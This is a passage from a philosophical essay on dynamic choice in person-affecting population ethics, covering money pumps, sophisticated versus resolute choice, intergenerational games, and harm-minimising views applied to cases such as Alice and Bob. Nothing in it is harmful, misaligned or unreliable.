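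Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, defeat this defence by reversing the order of the offers. They call the result the Upfront Money Pump. The agent starts with A, and the exploiter first invites her to accept A-minus and be done. If she refuses, she can take B and be done. If she refuses that as well, she can take C or keep A. Applied to the four outcomes above, with the new person coming into existence only after the last choice, backward induction goes as follows:

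| Node | Agent who compares in pairs | Presentist |
|---|---|---|
| Last: C or A | C (21 against 20) | C (21 against 20) |
| Middle: B, or go on to C | B (total of 41 against 31) | go on (21 against 11) |
| First: A-minus, or go on | A-minus (15 against 11, because going on leads to B) | go on (21 against 15, because going on leads to C) |
| Result | A-minus | C |

The agent who compares in pairs ends with A-minus, so the existing person loses 5 units and nobody gains. The agent could have kept A just by refusing every offer. Her foresight causes the loss, because she accepts A-minus to avoid B.

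The loss can also be larger. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a longer version, the Ruinous Upfront Money Pump, in which the agent pays over a million dollars to keep what she already had. The same structure works with welfare. Suppose the last offer is C with a loss of half a unit for the existing person, the offer before it is B with a loss of one unit, the one before that is A with a loss of one and a half, and so on back to the first. In pairwise comparisons, the agent still ranks each offer above the one that would follow it. With eighteen offers, she begins by accepting A with a loss of 9 units, which leaves the existing person with 11 instead of 20.

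### Objections to the pump

An earlier pump by Rabinowicz also worked against agents with foresight, but it relied on an exploiter who repeats every offer the agent refuses. The agent makes all three trades because she expects that, if she refused the first, she would accept the next two and end up with B. She must therefore trust herself to choose rationally after an irrational refusal. Rabinowicz suggested that she could treat a past refusal as an isolated mistake. Dougherty replied in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that this does not help with agents who already have little confidence in their own rationality. He also noted that Rabinowicz had wrongly claimed that only the last choice could follow a mistake, since an agent who refuses the first offer still has two choices to make.

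In the Upfront Money Pump, as in the two-stage case, each recommended choice ends the tree, so a weaker assumption is enough. Suppose that going on at the first node were rational. The agent would then reach the middle node without having made a mistake. If going on were rational there too, she would reach the last node, again without a mistake, and choose C. But she prefers B to C, so going on at the middle node is not rational, and she would take B. Since she prefers A-minus to B, going on at the first node is not rational either. Gustafsson (2024) restates the pump in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable* and remarks that the point has not quite caught on. He cites two recent works, one of which is Johann Frick's 2022 chapter on a paradox about adding people to a population.

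One might object that the agent never really had A, because at the first node she cannot make her later self choose it. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that taking A-minus is reasonable given the agent's preferences. Its argument is against the preferences themselves, whose circular structure puts A out of reach. An agent who preferred A to C would refuse every offer and keep A.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed offers a more ingenious defence, self-regulation. Where she can, the agent avoids any step that might lead through permissible choices to an outcome she would not have picked from the whole menu. A-minus is such an outcome, because A beats A-minus and also beats B, the only outcome that A-minus beats. She therefore refuses the first offer. Gustafsson replies that her refusal is still irrational by the argument from the weaker assumption, and he builds another money pump for her. She starts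 with an equal chance of A, B or C, and she can pay a small price to keep that gamble and receive no further offers. If she refuses, after the draw an exploiter offers to swap the outcome she drew for the one she prefers to it, at twice the price, and she accepts. Either way she ends up with an equal chance of A, B or C, at the single price or the double one. Self-regulation cannot forbid both options, so she pays the single price for a gamble she already had.

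Another way out is metaphysical, and *Money-Pump Arguments* considers it for a similar circle in population ethics. The agent prefers B to C only if the same new person exists in both. But B and C lie on different branches, and one might hold that a person could not have come into existence through any chain of causes other than the actual one. B and C would then contain different new people. An agent who treats the existence of each as neutral would compare only the existing person's 11 and 21 and prefer C to B, so the ranking would no longer be circular. Gustafsson finds this doctrine as doubtful as the claim that there is only one way each of us could die. It is much stronger than the familiar idea that a person must come from a particular egg and sperm, which allows a couple with one frozen embryo to have the same child by either branch.

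Dougherty designed his own money pump to work without predictions. His victim, Jones, holds a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream, and her preferences among the flavours are circular. She prefers to make each trade whatever she does about the others, and after making them all she has the same three pints and less money. The pump works because she can hold several pints at once and because her preference between two flavours doesn't depend on what else she has. Dougherty says that the argument does not apply to preferences over indivisible alternatives. A, B and C seem to be indivisible, because each describes everyone there is, and nobody can hold all three. Backward induction therefore remains the more useful tool for a circular ranking of populations.

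### Who escapes, and why

The presentist in the table escapes because the new person does not exist at any node. She ranks all four outcomes by the existing person's welfare alone, with C first at 21, then A at 20, A-minus at 15 and B at 11. This ranking has no circle in it and stays the same throughout the tree. The presentist goes on twice and chooses C, which is the best outcome for the only person who counts, and the new person gets a life at 10. (The harm-minimising view instead puts A first when all four outcomes are on the menu.)

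Her success depends on when the new person comes into existence. If the agent first had to choose between creating the new person and staying at A, and only then between B and C, she would face the two-stage case again. At the second choice the new person would count, so she would pick B, with its total of 41. Foreseeing that this would leave the existing person with 11, she would stay at A and never reach C.

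Whether a necessitarian loses in the Upfront Money Pump depends on what counts as "available". At the middle node she can take B, or go on and then choose between C and A. If A counts as available there, the new person's existence is still unsettled, so she ignores the new person, as the presentist does, and ends up with C. But a sophisticated necessitarian might say that A is not available in any sense that matters, because she knows she would choose C. The new person will then exist whether she takes B or goes on, so the new person counts and she prefers B. At the first node, going on now leads to B. The new person's existence again depends on her choice, so she takes A-minus, because 15 is more than 11. Using her predictions in this way reproduces the circular ranking and leads to the same loss. To avoid that loss, she has to count A as available even though she predicts that she will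 not choose it.

### Generations as players in a game

The agent in the two-stage case is a single person who changes her mind. A similar problem arises when each generation decides how many people to create next, but other people give the later verdict. The economist Partha Dasgupta has worked on this problem since the 1960s. In *Lives and well-being* (1988), he argued that we should not expect one overall ethical ordering of social states when the size of future generations is open to choice. In *Population, Consumption and Resources* (1997), he distinguished potential people from future people, who will exist, and developed a "generation-relative" ethics. He showed that the best population size under this ethics can be considerably smaller than under classical utilitarianism. According to a review of his later book, *Partha Dasgupta. Time and the Generations*, the decision maker in this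 theory chooses as a potential parent would.

Maskin, in *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death*, sets out the structure of Dasgupta's models. In the version with two stages, N₀ people already exist and choose how many more people, N₁, to create. Everyone then shares the available output equally. If U is the well-being that each person gets from an equal share, and μ is the weight on people who do not exist yet, the existing population chooses N₁ to maximise

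N₀ × U + μ × N₁ × U

U depends on N₁ because natural resources are limited, so more people eventually means less for each. If μ is 1, this is total utilitarianism. Dasgupta argues that μ should be less than 1 because people may give some priority to themselves and those around them. But once the N₁ people exist, they will give themselves full weight and discount the generation after them, so the weights change with each birth, much as Bob's weight does.

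Dasgupta does treat the outcome of this conflict as an equilibrium. Maskin reports that in Dasgupta's model with an indefinite succession of generations, population choices over time are a Nash equilibrium of a game between the generations, in which each generation does the best it can while taking the others' choices as given. Maskin agrees with the general approach but recommends subgame perfect equilibrium instead, because later generations would probably make different choices if the present generation had more or fewer children, and the present generation should take those responses into account.

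A variation on the two-stage case shows how the two kinds of equilibrium can differ. Suppose the agents at the first and second nodes are separate players, and the first cares about Alice while the second cares about the total. If Bob is created, the second player can either give Alice 3.5 and Bob 5 or give each of them 1. In one Nash equilibrium, the first player does not create Bob, and the second intends to give each of them 1 if he exists. Given that intention, the first player does best to leave Alice at 3, and the second player loses nothing by having the intention because she never acts on it. But the intention is not credible, because if Bob existed, the second player would choose the total of 8.5 over the total of 2. Subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such intentions by requiring every player to choose well at every node, including those nobody reaches. Backward induction finds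 such an equilibrium in a tree with finitely many nodes, so Maskin's proposal is closer to sophisticated choice. In this variation, backward induction leads the first player to create Bob, and Alice has 3.5.

Dasgupta has also addressed the circular rankings that arise when potential people count for less. According to the abstract of his lecture *Birth and Death* on PhilEvents, the apparent intransitivity is "illusory", because the population whose standpoint matters is not the same in every comparison. The presentist can say something similar about her two verdicts on Alice and Bob, but Alice still does not get the 4 she could have had.

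Dasgupta and Maskin hold that no generation should try to settle the size of any generation after the next, because that is for future people to decide. A generation that would like its successors to carry out its plan can only predict what they will do and adjust its own choices. The agent who creates Bob, by contrast, will make the second choice herself, so she can at least ask whether she has to act on her new verdict.

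## Resolute choice: keeping to the plan after the new being exists

A resolute agent can create Bob and still give Alice 4, as planned. McClennen (1990) gives the standard defence of this strategy in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, arguing that a rational agent can adopt a plan, reach a point where she would otherwise choose differently, and carry the plan out because it is her plan.

### McClennen's defence

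McClennen sets out several conditions on how an agent should move through a decision tree. Each looks plausible by itself, but they can conflict. One, dynamic consistency, requires an agent to continue with a plan that she was right to adopt, provided she has made no mistake since. Another, separability, requires her to ignore the options she has already passed up. An agent whose verdicts will shift can't meet both conditions and also follow the plan she ranked highest at the start. The sophisticated agent gives up that plan and looks for another, whereas McClennen gives up separability.

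McClennen describes a resolute agent as an earlier self who plans and a later self who acts. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, Adrian Piper finds two reasons in McClennen's work why the later self would obey the earlier one. The first is that the two are not fully independent, since the rule the earlier self arrives at by deliberating guides her later choices and shapes her later preferences. The second is that the later self would like to break the resolve but has an incentive to keep it when resolute choice gives the best result for the two selves together.

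Piper gives the example of Dennis, who is planning a diet. At first he would rather follow the diet voluntarily than have his jaws wired shut. Later he would rather have his jaws wired than break the diet, and when the time comes to eat, he would rather break the diet than follow it. If Dennis is sophisticated, he foresees the lapse and has his jaws wired. If he is resolute, he keeps to the diet without the wiring, which he presumably prefers to being wired at every stage. Even when the time comes to eat, he can remind himself that if he were unable to keep to the diet, his jaws would be wired.

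McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, made a similar claim about groups. He argued that people can all gain from living under constitutional rules, but only if they commit to treating the rules as real constraints on what they may choose. The standard theory of rational choice treats a rule as only a "maxim", which McClennen thinks forces people to settle for a second-best outcome.

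### The resolute agent in the two-stage case

Applying this defence to Alice and Bob goes beyond anything McClennen wrote, and he might not have accepted it. A resolute presentist or necessitarian creates Bob, planning to favour Alice. At the second node she would prefer to favour Bob, but she keeps to the plan, so Alice has 4 and Bob has 1. This leaves open how she should rank whole plans.

| Strategy | Outcome | Value if only Alice counts | Value if both count |
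|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | No Bob; Alice has 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Naive | Alice has 2, Bob has 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Resolute | Alice has 4, Bob has 1 | 4 | 5 |

The resolute outcome is better than the sophisticated one by the agent's earlier standard, 4 against 3, and by her later standard, 5 against 3. If we cannot compare Bob's life with his never existing, only Alice's welfare is left to compare, and she still does better with 4 than with 3. Both selves therefore do better if the later one can be trusted, as McClennen's second answer requires. The later self is in much the same position as Parfit's hitchhiker, who would rather not pay his driver once he is safely in town, but is there only because the driver relied on him to pay.

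Rabinowicz grants that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but he denies that rationality requires resolute choice. The arrangement that would give Alice 2.5 and Bob 5 illustrates the first point. The naive presentist wasted half a unit by cancelling it. The resolute presentist also cancels it, but she ends with 4 for Alice and 1 for Bob. Bob gets 4 less than he would have under the arrangement, but Alice at least gets 1.5 more.

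### Keeping a plan and binding oneself

Unlike Ulysses at the mast, the resolute agent is free to abandon her plan at the second node, and some writers doubt that she could keep to it. Verbeek (2007) discusses the view of the social theorist Jon Elster, who recommends that an agent in Ulysses' position treat the problem as foreseeable weakness of will and use a commitment device. Elster is sceptical that people can choose against their own preferences. He defines preferring one option to another as choosing it when both are available. By that definition, an agent who favours Alice at the second node prefers to favour Alice, so she had no contrary preference to overcome.

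Commitment devices usually cost something. Suppose that before Bob exists the agent can sign an irrevocable trust that fixes the division in Alice's favour, and that the legal fees leave Alice with 3.5 instead of 4. Bob has 1 either way. A sophisticated presentist who knows that she would otherwise favour Bob will sign, because 3.5 is more than the 3 that Alice has without him. But she could have created Bob, signed nothing and favoured Alice, which would have been better for Alice and no worse for Bob. In the case of the arrangement, she avoided the naive agent's pointless loss by predicting her own later choice, but here the same prediction leads her to accept a pointless loss. The resolute agent avoids the fees because she will favour Alice as planned without a trust.

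In this enlarged case, Bob is no worse off under resolute choice than under sophisticated choice, but he can make a different complaint against each agent. The sophisticated agent, who signed the trust, acted against his interests before he existed, when on her own view they did not count. By the time they do count, she can do nothing for him. The resolute agent gives him 1 even though she can still give him 5 and believes that his interests count as much as Alice's.

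### Alice gains and Bob pays

Dennis gives up a good dinner and gets better health. Since the loss and the benefit are both his, it makes sense to ask whether the plan is worth it to him. When the agent in the two-stage case keeps to her plan, Alice gains 2 and Bob loses 4, compared with the other division. Bob had no part in making the plan. McClennen's later self is supposed to give up something of her own for a larger gain that she shares, but here the agent gives up something of Bob's.

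The same thing happens in the version of Shah's trades where the offer of improvement comes after the birth. A resolute presentist plans to refuse to pay for any improvement, and takes the cent for creating a slightly happy person. After the child is born, someone offers to make the child's life very happy for a dollar. The presentist now thinks this is well worth a dollar, but she sticks to her plan and refuses. She avoids the naive agent's loss of 99 cents, but most of us would not praise her for it.

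A defender of resolve can reply that Bob has a good life and would not have existed if the agent were sophisticated. Although he loses 4 units because she is resolute, he therefore has little basis for wishing that she were not.

This is a good defence of the first choice. When the agent creates Bob intending to favour Alice, she makes Alice better off and gives Bob a life worth living, and it is difficult to say whom she has wronged. The defence is less convincing for the second choice, because Bob's non-existence is no longer possible and the only alternative to giving him 1 is giving him 5. Parents might tell their younger daughter that they are spending her university money on her sister because they would not have had a second child on any other terms. This may be true, and she may be glad that they had her, but she can still ask why they don't pay for her now, since doing so would not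 undo her birth.

Even if it is good for Bob that the agent is resolute, and being resolute consists in acting this way, it does not follow that he must accept the act. Bob benefited from the agent's expectation, at the first node, that she would favour Alice. If she then unexpectedly favoured him, he would keep that benefit and gain 4 more units, while Alice would lose. A defence of the second choice therefore has to rest on something owed to Alice, not on Bob's gratitude.

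Alice has a claim of a sort, because she ends up with 2 if the agent favours Bob and would have had 3 if nobody had created him. But this claim does not justify everything the resolute agent does for her. Suppose the second node also offers a division with 3.2 for Alice and 3 for Bob. The agent would still rather favour Bob outright, since the total is then 7 rather than 6.2, so if she is sophisticated she does not create him. If she is resolute in the usual way, she creates him and gives Alice 4 and Bob 1. A milder resolve, to leave Alice a little better off than she would have been without Bob, would have been enough to make his creation worthwhile for Alice. Both resolves are better than not creating Bob by both of the agent's standards, so McClennen's argument from mutual gain gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The reply that Bob would not otherwise exist does not show why he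 should have 1 when he could have had 3 on terms that were already good enough for Alice.

In other trees the reply is false, because Bob would have existed and flourished even if the agent had been sophisticated rather than resolute. Suppose the second node offers either 4 for Alice and 1 for Bob, or 3.9 for Alice and 100 for Bob. A sophisticated presentist foresees that she would choose the second division, and she still creates Bob, because Alice would get only 3 without him. A resolute presentist adopts the plan that is best for Alice and keeps to it, which gives Alice 0.1 more and Bob 99 less. McClennen's argument fails here too, because by the standard the agent would apply once Bob exists, the sophisticated outcome is better, with a total of 103.9 against 5. Within this family of cases, the argument supports resolve only where an agent without it would not create Bob or would accept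 a loss to bind herself.

### Whether choice should look only forward

A more general objection applies to resolute choice whoever bears the cost. The agent at the second node can affect only what happens from then on, so it is hard to see why a plan she made earlier should matter. Economists call separability "consequentialism", a narrower use of the word than in ethics, and Peter Hammond is its best-known defender. *Money-Pump Arguments* develops the objection by asking what it is about a resolute agent that keeps her to her plan. Gustafsson finds six answers in the literature and rejects them all as replies to money pumps. Here they are applied to Alice and Bob:

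| Approach | What happens at the second node | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | She favours Alice although, all things considered, she prefers to favour Bob | Choosing against one's overall preference is irrational |
| Revision | Adopting the plan has made her prefer to favour Alice | If she has to change her preferences to stay out of trouble, the old ones still look irrational |
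| Constraint | Adopting the plan has left her unable to favour Bob | People can still depart from plans they have adopted |
| Second-order | She prefers to favour Bob, but also wants to be steadfast, and this wins | The wish to be steadfast belongs among her overall preferences already |
| Fine-grained | She prefers favouring Alice as planned to favouring Bob against the plan | Having once made a plan is no reason to keep to it |
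| Conservative | She favours Bob, because she keeps a plan only when she does not prefer to break it | It is hard to see what would be irrational about departing from a plan in the cases where this approach applies |

Gustafsson adds that revising one's preferences or constraining oneself is an extra option at the first node. It should appear in the tree, and it may have a cost, such as the trust's legal fees. Revision has another drawback in the two-stage case. An agent who sincerely prefers to favour Alice after Bob exists must give a unit of Bob's welfare less than half the weight of a unit of Alice's. The agent has then changed her moral view to fit her plan, and person-affecting philosophers have no special reason to like the new view.

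The philosopher David Gauthier offered a rationale for the counter-preferential approach. He argued that the agent has a reason to follow the plan because she does better by adopting and following it than she would have done by never adopting it. *Money-Pump Arguments* answers that this is a good reason at the first node but not at the second, where her alternative is to break the plan, which she prefers. Gauthier's rationale has the same weakness as the reply to Bob, because both compare the resolute outcome with one that is no longer available.

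Defenders of resolve can question whether rationality forbids looking back at all. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), which is about attitudes to uncertain prospects, examines what it considers the best argument for separability, that agents who violate it end up badly off by their own standards. The paper argues that this argument fails whether or not those attitudes help define the agent's ends in their own right. If they do, nobody can establish that her choices over time are irrational. This suggests that the resolute agent's strategy may be rationally permissible, but it does not settle the moral question of whether she may use it at Bob's expense.

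In ethics, the past often matters. Suppose Alice agreed to Bob's creation only because the agent promised her 4 units of welfare. Breaking the promise would wrong Alice, and even a forward-looking agent can count the broken promise as part of the outcome. If breaking it is worse than losing 2 units of welfare, the agent will prefer to favour Alice and won't need to be resolute. This seems to me the natural way to rescue the fine-grained approach, but it wouldn't work if the agent had only a private plan that nobody relied on.

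In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) also rejected consequentialism in the economists' sense. He defended people whose attitudes to risk violate expected utility theory, the standard theory on which a rational agent maximises the probability-weighted average of her utilities. Critics said that such people would abandon their own plans as soon as some of the uncertainty had cleared up. Machina replied that they would do so only if they ignored the risks they had already borne. If their later preferences take those risks into account, they will prefer to do what they planned, so unlike McClennen's resolute choosers, they have no contrary preference to overcome.

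His well-known example is a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, whom *Money-Pump Arguments* calls Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than just hand it to one of them. The coin comes up in Abigail's favour, and the mother now prefers to give Abigail the treat, although giving it to Benjamin was just as good before the toss. Gustafsson thinks this shows only that she cares about fairness. Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different final outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly, so the mother can be forward-looking and still honour the toss.

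On either reading, the example gives little support to the agent who favours Alice. Benjamin's mother can remind him after he loses that he had an equal chance of winning, whereas Bob never had a chance of getting 5 under the resolute plan. The agent herself passed up the outcome available at the first node, and it involved no risk that anyone had borne.

### People in suitcases

Kacper Kowalczyk has tested sophisticated and resolute choice on another moral view whose verdicts change partway through a decision tree. His argument is in "People in Suitcases", a chapter of his thesis, *Persons, Populations, and Value* (2020), that became a journal article in 2022. It begins with a runaway trolley and three people, Aye, Bea and Cee, who are trapped in suitcases. Two of the suitcases are on the track and the third is on a footbridge above it, but nobody knows who is in which. Pushing a lever drops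 the third suitcase in front of the trolley, killing the person inside and saving the other two. Each person has a 1/3 chance of dying if the agent pushes the lever and a 2/3 chance if she doesn't, so pushing it is in everyone's interest.

Many people think it wrong to harm one person to help others, yet find it hard to object when everyone involved would want the agent to act. What Kowalczyk calls ex-ante deontology accommodates both thoughts. On this view, the agent should do whatever gives everyone the best prospects, even if someone will be harmed to help others, but should otherwise not harm people in that way. She should therefore push while nobody knows who is where, but not once they know.

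The view causes trouble when people find out where they are partway through the act. In Case One, the agent has to start pushing a rusty lever at noon and keep pushing until the trolley arrives, but by one o'clock everyone will have looked out of their suitcases. If she follows the view one step at a time, she starts at noon and stops at one. Two people die, as they would have if she had walked away, and the person on the footbridge suffers a mild trauma from the narrow escape. A sophisticated agent foresees that she would stop, so she never starts.

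The sophisticated agent does badly in Case Two. The lever now works smoothly, and she can push it at noon or wait until one o'clock to decide. If she pushes at noon, the two survivors hear an extra hour of screaming and are mildly traumatised. She knows that if she waits, she will learn who is on the footbridge and refuse to push. So she pushes at noon, which leaves one person dead and two traumatised. Waiting and then pushing would have left one dead and two unharmed. Kowalczyk objects that the agent makes people worse off for nothing and avoids free information that bears on her choice. In a further variation, she would even take a pill to forget who is where.

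The resolute agent waits until one o'clock and then pushes, because pushing was in everyone's interest at noon. She avoids the pointless trauma and has no reason to shun information. Judith Jarvis Thomson defended a view of this kind in 1990, though Kowalczyk thinks that she later changed her mind. He rejects it for three reasons:

- It makes the permissibility of harming someone depend on seemingly irrelevant facts about the past. Suppose an agent foresaw in 1990 that she would face this choice in 2020, with everyone's position in plain view. Whether she may push in 2020 would depend on whether she also foresaw, in 1990, who would be in which suitcase.
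- It gives no clear point at which to stop looking back. Kowalczyk notes that Hammond made a similar point about resolute choice in 1983, as did Machina in 1989.
- It undermines the intuitions about cases that draw people to deontology. We could no longer look at a footbridge and be confident that pushing is wrong, because the answer might depend on what someone knew decades ago.

Kowalczyk concludes that compromises like ex-ante deontology are unstable, and that we must either prohibit such harms even when everyone would want the agent to act or give up the prohibition altogether. He prefers to give it up.

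His chapter is about harming people who already exist, so extending the result to creating people takes some care. The objection to sophisticated choice carries over well. Like the agent who pushes the lever at noon, the presentist who signs the trust accepts a needless loss to get something settled before her own verdict changes. The case for resolve is harder to extend. At noon, Aye, Bea and Cee would all have asked the agent to adopt the plan and keep to it, because each was more likely to be saved by it than killed. Thomson's defence relies on this advantage to every member of the group. Bob did not yet exist to be asked, and he was certain from the start to be the one who would lose by the plan. The plan could be said to have benefited him by bringing him into existence, but as Thornley notes, person-affecting views commonly deny that existing can be better for a person than not existing.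 In favour of resolve, though, Bob ends up with a good life, whereas the person on the footbridge ends up dead.

Kowalczyk's first objection to resolve applies with little change. Suppose two parents each have an Alice and a Bob, and each can choose between the same two divisions. One had Bob as part of a plan to favour Alice. The other had him by accident, with no plan at all. If both are resolute, the first should favour Alice and the second should favour Bob, though the children's needs are identical in the two families. (Thornley raises a related worry about past choices against some person-affecting views.)

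The problem of how far back to look is easier for McClennen than for the view Kowalczyk attacks. A resolute agent in McClennen's sense keeps to a plan she actually adopted, so she only needs to look back to when she adopted it. But if she goes on creating people, she will have several plans to keep. Before Bob existed, she planned to favour Alice over him. Before creating a third child, Carl, she may plan to favour Alice and Bob over him. Keeping to every plan would then rank the children in the order she created them, and Carl would come last however much he stood to gain.

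## Does judging whole plans restore consistency?

A resolute agent still has to decide which plan to keep to. Whole-plan evaluation, which ranks complete plans by their outcomes, seems a natural way to decide. But finding the best plan is a separate problem from carrying it out, so this method may not stop her verdicts from changing. Shah kept the two problems apart in the comments under his post, where he also contrasted local decision rules with global ones, which select an entire policy at once.

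### Ignoring people who are absent from some outcomes

One global rule that Shah mentions compares complete outcomes and ignores any happy person who does not exist in all of them. In his example, the agent can stop after zero, one, two or three trades. The possible person does not exist if the agent makes no trades or all three, so the rule ignores that person's welfare and compares the outcomes only by money. The agent therefore plans to stop after the creation trade, one cent richer. Because the agent ranks the outcomes by a single sum of money, the ranking cannot be cyclic.

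This is necessitarianism applied once, to the full list of outcomes. If the agent in the two-stage case applies it again at the second node, her verdict shifts to Bob, as before. To keep to her plan of favouring Alice, she has to apply the rule at the start and never again.

The group of people who exist in every outcome can also be very small. *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) points out that almost anything we do on Earth soon changes which people are conceived, so the existence of nearly all future people depends on our choices. The philosopher Michael Plant accepts this consequence and argues for concentrating on short-run benefits to long-lived creatures that already exist, such as humans and dogs but not chickens. In a comment on Shah's post, Devin Kalish noted that a large set of outcomes may have nobody in common, which leaves the rule with nobody's welfare to compare.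 Long plans make this worse because they add outcomes, and an extra outcome can remove people from the group but never add any.

### Beckstead's objections

For the other problems with this rule, Shah refers readers to the fourth chapter of Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). The chapter examines views on which "extra" people count for less or not at all. Its cases involve single choices, so they test how a view ranks outcomes, not whether anyone would stick to a plan.

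Several of them are aimed at views that ignore extra people with good lives but count those with bad ones:

- A couple can have a child with an excellent life or a different child with a fairly good one. Both children are extra, so the view finds nothing to choose between them.
- A mother can have a child with a 99.99% chance of a flourishing life and a 0.01% chance of a life not worth living, or a child whose life will certainly be neutral. Only the small risk counts, so the neutral life comes out better.
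- Everyone agrees to have no more children, and the people alive are all slightly better off as a result. On this view, human extinction is then an improvement.
- In one possible future almost everyone has an excellent life but a few have a painful disease that makes life not worth living. In the other there is nobody. The view prefers the empty future.

One could answer the second case by pointing to the child's overall prospects, which are excellent. Beckstead replies that the mother might have a different child in each possible result. No single child would then have those prospects, but he argues that the first option would still be clearly better.

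Giving extra people a little weight helps with extinction, since there could be so many of them, but other problems remain. Suppose a good life has value 100 and a bad one −100, and the agent counts the good lives of extra people at 5% and their bad lives in full. A child with a 95% chance of a good life then has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 100 = −0.25, which is worse than a neutral life. Counting the bad lives at 5% too would avoid this, but then it could be better to create someone who will suffer terribly than to let an existing person suffer much less.

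A higher weight for extra people, if still below full weight, faces an objection based on Derek Parfit's case of two medical programmes. One treats pregnant women for a condition that would handicap their children. The other finds women with a different condition before they conceive and advises them to wait two months, so that they have a different child without the handicap. Each programme would lead to 1,000 fewer handicapped children. Beckstead thinks the programmes are equally good, but any discount on extra people favours the first, and at half weight the first would count for twice as much as the second.

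Beckstead grants that one case favours person-affecting views. A philanthropist can either restore the sight of ten blind people or pay couples to have ten children they would not otherwise have had. Most of us would help the blind people, which is hard to explain if extra people count in full. Beckstead considers this problem smaller than the others.

Some of his cases are stronger than others. Someone who accepts Narveson's slogan may not mind a voluntary and painless end to humanity. Indifference between the two possible children is harder to accept, and resolute choice doesn't help there, because the ranking itself is faulty.

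### Counting shortfalls instead

Beckstead's survey omits Christopher Meacham's harm-minimising view, published in 2012. This view also compares complete outcomes, but it counts everyone who exists in the outcome being assessed. On this view, the agent in the two-stage case should not create Bob, and she needs no resolve to follow through because her ranking does not reverse at the second node.

Meacham also matches up people in different outcomes, so that a child with a fairly good life can be matched with the child who would have had an excellent one. The first child then has a shortfall, which answers the first of Beckstead's cases. The matching does not help with extinction. In Meacham's own example, the agent can bring about a future with three people at welfare levels 1, 2 and 3, a future with three people at level 2, or a future with no people. Somebody in the unequal future has 1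 but could have had 2, and somebody in the equal future has 2 but could have had 3. The empty future involves no harm, so the view requires the agent to choose it.

If only one of the two populated futures were available, it would involve no harm, and the agent could permissibly choose either it or the empty future. So whether she may let people exist depends on whether she has a second way of populating the future.

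### A reversal with nobody newly created

Such an option can disappear partway through a tree, as it does with the four outcomes used earlier to test sophisticated choice. The existing person has 20 in A, 15 in A-minus, 11 in B and 21 in C. The new person has 30 in B and 10 in C, and comes into existence only after the last choice. The agent can accept A-minus first, then B, and finally choose between C and A.

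When all the options are available, the existing person could have at most 21 and the new person at most 30. In A, the existing person falls short of that maximum by 1. In C, the existing person has no shortfall, but the new person falls short by 20.

| Harm totals | A | A-minus | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First node, all four available | 1 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Middle node | 1 | off the menu | 10 | 20 |
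| Last node | 1 | off the menu | off the menu | 0 |

The harm-minimiser plans to refuse every offer and keep A. Once she has refused B, the most the new person could have is 10. C then gives both people the best they can still get, so it moves from last to first in her ranking. Nobody has been born in the meantime and she has learned nothing. Her evaluations are dynamically inconsistent because she now has fewer options, whereas the presentist's were inconsistent because more people had come to count.

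Other ways of ranking whole plans have the same problem. In a comment under a later forum post, Michael St. Jules described a two-step method based on Dasgupta's work. It first removes every outcome that is worse overall than another with the same people, then picks the remaining outcome that is best for those who exist in all of them. With the full menu, the method removes C because B is better overall and A-minus because A is better overall, and then A beats B by 20 to 11. At the last node, B is no longer available, so C is not removed, and it beats A by 21 to 20.

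St. Jules has also suggested using voting methods designed for elections in which the candidates beat one another in a cycle. In units of welfare, A beats B by 9, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 1. A method that sets aside the narrowest victory ranks A first, but if B is no longer available, the cycle disappears and C wins.

### Whether the rest of the menu should matter

These methods violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the ranking of two options should not depend on whether a third is available. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser is said to have ordered apple pie rather than blueberry, then switched to blueberry when he heard there was also cherry. St. Jules described the two-step method under Thornley's post *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (posted as EJT, 2024). The post objects to a pattern called "Losers Can Dislodge Winners",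 in which a new option makes an old one wrong although the new one is wrong too.

The harm-minimiser does this with Bob. Suppose she can only leave him uncreated or create him and favour Alice. The total harm is 1 if she doesn't create him and 0 if she does, so she creates him. If she could also create him and favour him, the totals would be 1 for not creating him, 4 for favouring Alice and 2 for favouring Bob, so she wouldn't create him. Favouring Alice would be more harmful because Bob would get 1 when he could have had 5, even though she wouldn't choose the option that gives him 5.

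St. Jules found the comparison with pies misleading because no one can explain why cherry should count against apple, whereas a person-affecting view gives a reason for the change. The fact that Bob could have 5 seems relevant to whether 1 is good enough for him.

Lukas Gloor gave a fuller defence in the discussion under Shah's post, where he said that his view violates the independence condition and that he thought this was okay. He regards person-affecting principles as standards by which new people can hold their creators to account. He compares population ethics, from the new people's perspective, to a court hearing where the creator's alternatives are relevant evidence. He therefore treats his selfish millionaire differently from the poor family whose child has the same prospects.

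He asks creators only to give possible people's interests some minimal consideration, not to do the best they can for them. In a comment to EJT, he imagined two possible people who don't know which of them would have a welfare level of 1 and which 100. They might want both to be created, or neither, or only the happier one, but they would never want only the one with 1. A creator who picks that option without a good reason has not given their interests even minimal consideration.

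A case from Tomi Francis puts pressure on the harm-minimising version of this idea. A hundred people exist, and ten billion more could:

| Outcome | The hundred | The ten billion | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody new | 40 each | do not exist | 100 |
| Equality | 41 each | 41 each | 590 billion |
| Very happy newcomers | 40 each | 100 each | 100 |

Equality seems better than creating nobody, because the hundred gain and the newcomers are happy. The third outcome seems better than equality, because the newcomers gain enormously and the hundred lose little. So the third outcome seems better than creating nobody, although the two differ only in the existence of happy people, which was supposed to be neutral. A defender of menu-dependence can reply that equality is better than creating nobody only when the third outcome is unavailable, because choosing equality when the third is available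 harms the newcomers.

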